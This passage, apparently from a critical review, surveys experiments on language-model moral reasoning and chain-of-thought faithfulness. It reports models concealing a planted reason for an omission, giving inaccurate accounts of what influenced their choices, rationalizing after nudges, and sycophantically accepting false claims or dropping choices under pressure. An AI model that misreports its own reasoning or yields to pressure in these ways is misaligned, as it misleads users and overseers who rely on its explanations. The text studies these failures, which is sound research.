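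In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether reasoning first brings a model's advice closer to the values it says the advice should reflect. Given a request for advice, a model first rated whether a reply should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, including security, achievement and self-direction. It then wrote one reply immediately and another after four steps of structured reasoning. Another language model identified the values in each reply, and the researchers scored how well these matched the first ratings. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and random labels would score about 0.30.

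| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Reasoning made the match worse in three models and better in one. All four differences were statistically significant but small compared with the gap between any of the scores and 1. Rakshit and colleagues call the failure "pseudo-deliberation" because values that appear in the reasoning are missing from the reply. GPT-4o's reasoning, for example, often included achievement and power, but its advice left them out.

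A model may have good reason to leave a value out of its reply. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business, and the model has rated security, self-direction and achievement as values to encourage. While reasoning, it may decide that the user's savings matter most and write only about those. The scoring treats an unmentioned value as neutral, so this reply would match the ratings poorly, although it might be better advice. The models also gave their ratings without the four reasoning steps, so a mismatch after reasoning could mean that the model had revised its view, much as Dana might after ten minutes of thought.

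The scoring adds noise. The model that judged the replies agreed with human annotators at 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two human annotators agreed with each other more, at 0.75 for spotting values and 0.81 for scoring them.

Rakshit and colleagues then tried to repair GPT-4o's mismatches automatically. Revising its reasoning raised the score from 0.43 to 0.44 at best, while revising the finished reply raised it from 0.45 to 0.58. People also compared the original and revised replies without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the revised version in 57% to 60% of comparisons when the reasoning had been revised, and in 65% to 68% when the reply itself had been. This is some evidence that changes to the reasoning carry over only weakly to the reply. But the program that revised the replies had an easier task, because it knew the target values and edited the text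 that the judge would score.

These results are compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's. A model that thinks about the false hospital report has one rule to notice, and that rule favours one option. Career advice can respect ten values in many combinations, and reasoning gives a model no obvious way to return to the combination it named first. Rakshit and colleagues had no condition in which the model wrote an equally long text without deliberating, so they can't separate the effect of weighing values from the effect of a long, structured prompt.

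### Scoring the reasons on Kohlberg's scale

Reasoning might also improve models' justifications, even where it doesn't change their choices. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, using Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz and the stolen drug. One prompt asked for a direct answer, another told the model to reason step by step, and a third told it to answer as a moral philosopher.

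The researchers placed 86% of the more than 600 language-model responses in Stages 5 and 6, where people argue from abstract principles such as universal rights. They estimate that only about 20% of adults' responses fall in those stages and half fall in Stage 4, where people appeal to law and social order. The average stage was 5.20 with the direct prompt, 5.48 with step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 when the prompt assigned the role of a philosopher, but these differences could be due to chance.

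Kasat and colleagues argue that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that produces it in people, which they call "moral ventriloquism". The result does show that a sophisticated justification is poor evidence of deliberation, since models gave one whether or not the prompt asked them to deliberate. But the direct prompt did not prevent reasoning. A model could still write out reasons before its answer, and two of the 13, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, are trained to do so. The design therefore tests the effect of an instruction to reason, which is a weaker contrast than the one in Madur's experiment.

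Language models also assigned the stages. Kasat and colleagues used three as judges. The judges' average ratings were close, between 5.35 and 5.47, but similar averages don't show that they agreed about individual responses. No human checked the ratings. The judges may rate talk of rights and dignity highly because their own training rewarded it, in which case all three could share the same error. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also that Kohlberg's top stages resemble what developers train models to produce.

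The paper also claims that models reason at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma. I would set this claim aside, because the main text reports very high consistency for every model, but one graph's caption describes DeepSeek-V3.1's consistency as notably low.

Some models gave Stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that the researchers associated with Stages 3 and 4. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B and smallest in the two models trained to reason. Overall, though, justifications and choices were fairly strongly associated.

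A choice probably doesn't have a moral stage. Kohlberg classified people's reasons, and a high-stage argument can support either stealing the drug or leaving it. Kasat and colleagues sorted the choices into breaking a rule and following one, and one of their graphs treats rule-breaking as the choice that fits principled reasoning. But in their dilemma about whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth, nearly all the models followed the rule, and respect for the patient's right to know is a principled reason to do so. Some of the mismatches between the models' reasoning and choices may therefore be sound arguments for an ordinary choice.

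## Giving a language model someone else's reasons, or a choice it did not make

Turning a model's reasoning on and off shows how often its verdict changes, but not whether the model was following the content of the reasoning. To test that, some researchers have written part or all of the reasoning themselves. Others have adapted the Lund experiments by telling a model that it had made a choice it did not make.

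### An expert's argument in place of the model's own

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 moral dilemmas and recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write criteria for judging how well a model reasons about them. They used 30 of the dilemmas in a smaller experiment to test whether the reasoning determines the choice. Each dilemma offers two actions, and the experts had written about 500 words of reasoning in favour of each.

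Three reasoning models first thought for themselves and picked an action. The researchers then replaced each model's reasoning with an expert's text and recorded its choice again. The expert argued either for the action the model had picked or for the other one. These are the shares of choices that changed, averaged over five trials:

| Model | Expert argued for the model's choice | Expert argued against it |
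|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.3% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.6% | 92.3% |

The paper's table calls the second model GPT-5-mini, but its text names Qwen3-30B. The text is probably right, because outsiders cannot rewrite GPT-5-mini's reasoning.

Chiu and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought is probably faithful in moral dilemmas. But the experiment only shows that the reasoning in a model's context can determine its choice. A model could lean towards an action from the start, write reasoning to match, and still follow a substitute text that argued the other way. Its own reasoning would then not have produced its original choice.

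These rates are much higher than the 10% to 38% that Cox and colleagues got with flawed arguments and smaller models. Most of Cox and colleagues' questions were easy, whereas Chiu and colleagues wanted dilemmas in which both actions are defensible. The experts' arguments were presumably also better.

We can't tell how much the quality of the arguments mattered. A text that argues for an action also shows which action it favours, and a model may simply adopt that conclusion. If so, a bad 500-word argument would work as well as a good one. Chiu and colleagues could have checked this, because they also had experts write poor and middling arguments for one side of each dilemma. They used these to show that their scoring separates good reasoning from bad, but they do not report whether the poor arguments changed fewer choices than the good ones.

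### A planted thought

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a single thought at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. They chose 50 non-moral questions that asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each question had one item that appeared in almost every answer, which for the scientists was Albert Einstein.

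The planted thought was that the model should leave that item out. In the hateful version, the reason given was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. In the mild version, it was that pseudoscientific groups and political propaganda had co-opted his name.

The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein. Another language model judged whether the reply gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. Each figure below comes from 5,000 responses:

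| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the usual item, nothing planted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the usual item, hateful reason planted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the usual item, mild reason planted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Replies that gave the hateful reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Replies that gave the mild reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

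The planted thought changed most of the lists, so these models do use what is in their reasoning. But the quality of the reason seems to have mattered little. DeepSeek-R1 left Einstein out more often when the reason was hateful than when it was mild. The hateful version was also worded as an order, with capital letters and a final "NO Einstein", while the mild version said only that the model should avoid him. The models may have followed the instruction largely regardless of the reason.

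When asked, the models usually gave other explanations, such as prioritizing scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century or wanting a variety of fields. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment.

Some of the low rates may come from how the researchers counted. They say they asked the question after every response with a planted thought, which would include lists that still contained the item. DeepSeek-R1 named the item in 44% of its lists after the mild reason, and it could hardly explain an omission it had not made. If so, at most 56% of its replies could have given the reason, and the 35% that did would be most of those. The same correction barely changes the results for the hateful reason.

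A shopper who denied that the position of a pair of stockings had influenced her choice had no record of how she had made it. These models apparently had such a record, because each of them gave the hateful reason in at least some replies. A model that omits a reason it can read seems to be withholding it more than confabulating. Developers train models not to express hatred, and Qwen3-235B gave the mild reason four times as often as the hateful one, which suggests that it mostly left out what would sound bad.

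Hao and colleagues looked for evidence of a motive in Qwen3-8B's activations. While the model was explaining itself, its activations resembled a pattern associated with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, more than patterns associated with evil or dishonesty. The strongest correlations were .56 for sycophancy, .44 for evil and .41 for dishonesty. But the main analysis does not compare these activations with those of a model giving a true explanation, which may also resemble the sycophancy pattern because the model is explaining itself politely to a user either way.

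The models treated leaving the item out as their own decision only when the researchers put the thought in the models' reasoning. When the researchers put it in the user's message, the models said they had left the item out because the user asked them to.

### Omissions in the reasoning and omissions afterwards

Earlier studies found that models leave influences on their answers out of the reasoning itself. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that biasing the prompt could change models' answers, and that the chains of thought did not mention the bias. Those models reasoned only because the prompt told them to. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that models trained to reason still had the problem.

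In these studies, the influence was in the question, so anyone who relied on the reasoning would have missed it. In Hao's experiment, the influence appeared plainly in the reasoning, and the model left it out only when asked about it later. Someone who wants to know why a model reached a verdict should therefore read its reasoning before asking it to explain, but something in the question may also have influenced the verdict.

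### Endorsements without reasons

None of these experiments tested whether models follow good moral reasons more than bad ones, but *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether they follow good advice more than bad advice. Kim and Flanigan gave nine models 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS, a benchmark with an official answer to each question, and 1,000 factual questions. Every question had two options.

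They then added a nudge saying that experts or most people favoured one of the options. It gave no reasons. A helpful nudge favoured the official answer and a misleading one the other answer. Kim and Flanigan counted how often a helpful nudge corrected a wrong answer and how often a misleading nudge spoiled a right one:

| Questions and prompt | Wrong answers corrected by a helpful nudge | Right answers spoiled by a misleading nudge |
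|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Moral, with step-by-step reasoning | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| Moral, told to ignore other people's opinions | 17.2% | 16.3% |

On average, the models followed good advice somewhat more than bad advice on factual questions. On moral questions they followed both equally, which Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness. Individual models differed widely. Misleading advice turned 10% of Llama-3.1-70B's correct moral answers into wrong ones, compared with 68% of GPT-4o-mini's.

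We can learn very little from the equal rates on the moral questions about whether models can tell good moral advice from bad. Before any nudge, the nine models agreed with the official moral answers only 50.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o, which did best on the factual questions, scored 48.6%. If a model's answers are unrelated to the official ones, its "right" and "wrong" answers are two random halves of the same set, so a nudge towards the other option should work about equally often in both, however the model treats advice.

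Kim and Flanigan think the low scores show that models lack a stable standard for moral questions. But ETHICS includes many everyday cases that most people would find easy, so the low scores may also come from a problem in how the researchers turned its cases into two-option questions.

The models' willingness to change their answers does not depend on the official answers. On questions where at least seven of the nine models first gave the same answer, misleading nudges still reversed 34% of the moral answers they could have made worse. Haidt calls this kind of influence social persuasion. If a colleague tells Dana that most of the office thinks Robert did nothing wrong, she learns what the office thinks but nothing new about the promise.

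In these experiments, reasoning made the models more likely to follow a nudge that contained no argument. After a misleading nudge, GPT-4o changed 13% of its right moral answers when it answered directly and 34% when it reasoned first. Kim and Flanigan examined 500 cases in which a model had reasoned and then followed a misleading nudge. In 82% of the moral cases, the nudge had affected the reasoning. In 16%, the reasoning had reached the official answer, but the model then gave the other one. They describe the moral cases as rationalization, though the label "flawed reasoning" depends on the official answers being right.

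### The same cue pointing both ways

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for official answers by giving each model the same choice without a cue, with a cue favouring one option, and with a matching cue favouring the other. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without reasoning.

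Their main task was choosing which of two groups of people to save, such as five young people or six old ones. They also used BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral problems. The cues included a claim that survey respondents preferred one group, a statement of the user's preference, and a statement that a thoughtful AI assistant would favour that group. Another cue gave three examples in which someone had saved the favoured group even though it was smaller.

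On average, a cue shifted how often a model chose an option by 15 percentage points in the rescue task, 18 in BBQ and 12 in DailyDilemmas. Repeating a task without a cue changed these rates by only one to three points. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek chose one answer 47% of the time without a cue. Adding one sentence about what a thoughtful assistant would do lowered this to 2%, and the same sentence naming the other group raised it to 95%.

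In about 40% of the rescue and BBQ conditions where a model had shown no clear preference, cues moved it more easily one way than the other. On BBQ questions about income, models tended to attribute bad traits to poor people, but cues against the stereotype moved them much more than cues in its favour. This is some evidence that models respond selectively to moral pressure, which Kim and Flanigan's moral results could hardly have shown. The pattern didn't hold in the rescue task, where cues moved models more easily in the direction they already leaned.

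Some cues also pushed the model away from the option they favoured. This was true of 18% of the cues with a statistically significant effect in the rescue task and 11% in BBQ, but almost none in DailyDilemmas. When GPT-5.2 answered without reasoning, about three-quarters of the significant effects in both the rescue task and BBQ were in this direction. When models that reasoned moved away from the favoured option, their reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination. For instance, a model told to favour one nationality may treat the request as discriminatory and overcorrect.

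Reasoning made models less open to some kinds of influence and more open to others. It weakened the effect of appeals to the user's feelings or wishes in the rescue task, and left it about the same or slightly weaker in BBQ. It more than tripled the effect of the three examples in both tasks, apparently because the models treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. Three cases of someone saving the smaller group are not a moral reason to do the same, so the reasoning seems to have been partly about what the researcher wanted.

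Survey claims are the closest match to Kim and Flanigan's majority nudges. Reasoning weakened the effect of survey claims in the rescue task but strengthened it in BBQ, so the finding that reasoning makes models more compliant may hold only for some questions and models. Kim and Flanigan's models were also older, and most were not trained to reason.

### Naming the cue and denying its effect

After some of the choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked the model whether the prompt contained an attempt to influence it and, if so, whether the attempt had worked. In 78% of the trials from conditions where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue but reported that it had made no difference. Models often described the attempt precisely.

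The 78% may overstate how often the models were wrong, because the researchers measured the cue's effect across many trials but asked the models about single choices. Suppose a cue in favour of the young lowers the share of choices for them from 50% to 30%. In 100 trials, the model picks the old 70 times, but it would have picked them 50 times without the cue. If it denies the cue's influence on all 70 choices, it is right about 50 and wrong about 20. Likewise, some of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would have chosen the pair on the right wherever it was, so they were right to deny that its position influenced them.

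The denials are still not evidence of self-knowledge. GPT-5.2 denied an effect in 75% of its backfire trials on BBQ and 83% of those on the rescue task. If it could tell which choices the cue had changed, it should have admitted the influence about as often as the cue had worked. DeepSeek rarely moved the wrong way, but in 92% of the trials where it did, it said the cue had pushed it in that direction.

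### Swapped ratings of AI text

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the Lund researchers' swaps on people who rate AI text, because developers use such ratings to train language models. He recruited 50 people online and had each of them pick the better reply in 20 pairs. On ten of these trials, a new page then asked the participant to justify the choice. Six of those pages showed the chosen reply, and the other four showed the rejected reply under a heading that said the participant had selected it.

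Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none, which resembles the result with photographs. People in the Lund park survey noticed more, a third to a half of the changes to their moral opinions, perhaps because they had held those opinions for longer than these participants had held a preference between two paragraphs they had just skimmed.

Wu had language models compare each justification with both replies and then checked their classifications:

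| Justification | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen reply | 9% |
| Fitted the reply the participant had chosen | 34.5% |
| Fitted the swapped reply on the screen | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Participants let 91% of the swaps pass but clearly defended the wrong reply in only about a fifth. A third of the justifications described the original choice, for example by praising details that the reply on the screen did not contain. Wu calls this implicit detection, but participants may instead have written down the reasons they remembered without reading the page carefully. Nine people who had not objected to any swap at the time described the swap in a questionnaire at the end, though some may have worked it out only when the questions made them think back.

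### Telling a model that it chose the other reply

Wu then tested 15 language models on 200 pairs of replies. A model chose one reply and gave its reasons. Wu congratulated it on preferring the *other* reply and asked it to explain what made that one stronger. In a comparison condition, he used the same words but named the reply the model had chosen.

Nine of the 15 models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. In one early trial, DeepSeek-V3 criticized the rejected reply as unhelpful and repetitive, then accepted the false statement and called the same reply "focused, clear, and relevant".

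Wu repeated the test after removing the justifications from the models' first answers, leaving only the letter of the chosen reply. He left out the models' chains of thought in both versions. Acceptance of the false statements rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement, and one did better without its justifications.

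In the last condition, the researcher correctly named the reply the model had chosen but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. A coding error spoiled this condition for two models. Among the other 13, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time, although the researcher had offered no argument. Many of these models had just corrected false statements about their own choices, so a model can correctly report its choice and still abandon it when someone disagrees. Most of Wu's models gave up their choice under pressure, while Royzman's students gave up only their reasons, though a preference between two chat replies is probably easier to abandon than a verdict on incest.

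### Rereading and remembering

A person who objects to a swap has to remember her choice, or at least find that the new one seems wrong. A model in Wu's experiment can object just by comparing two pieces of text, because its first answer is still in the conversation. Dana would also notice a misquotation if she had a transcript of the lunch, but that would be little evidence of how well she remembered it or how strongly she felt about Robert.

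Similarly, Wu thinks the models that did worse without their reasons had been matching words. He thinks the six that did well either way went back to the original replies and evaluated them again. The experiment doesn't establish that they did, because the letter of the first choice was still in the conversation and would have been enough to show that the statement was false. It is also unclear why a model accepted the statement. DeepSeek-R1 may have missed the contradiction, or it may have noticed it and gone along with a friendly user. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the models gave in to open disagreement.

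Another difference between the experiments on people and models is that Wu's participants saw a page that no longer showed their real choice, while the models' first answers stayed in the conversation. A closer equivalent would be to change the model's first answer in the conversation and test whether the model defends the replacement.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, came close to this by hiding the first answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, showed it advice supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first one, and 32.5% when the researchers had replaced it with "xx". So seeing its first answer made the model more likely to repeat it, much as the false survey answers at Lund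 moved people's opinions towards those answers.

With the first answer hidden, the model still gave the same answer about two-thirds of the time. It could do this without remembering the answer, because it still had the question and could work out the answer again. A model might similarly object to a swapped moral verdict because it reaches its original verdict a second time. That would perhaps be a better sign of a settled moral view than remembering the words. A researcher could test this by deleting the model's verdict on Robert, telling it that it had excused him, and repeating this with other cases to see whether it objects more often when it gives the same verdict every time it starts afresh.

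Wu's participants could not have worked out their answers again in this way, because the justification page no longer showed the reply they had chosen. A third of their justifications still fitted that reply, so the details in those justifications must have come from memory.
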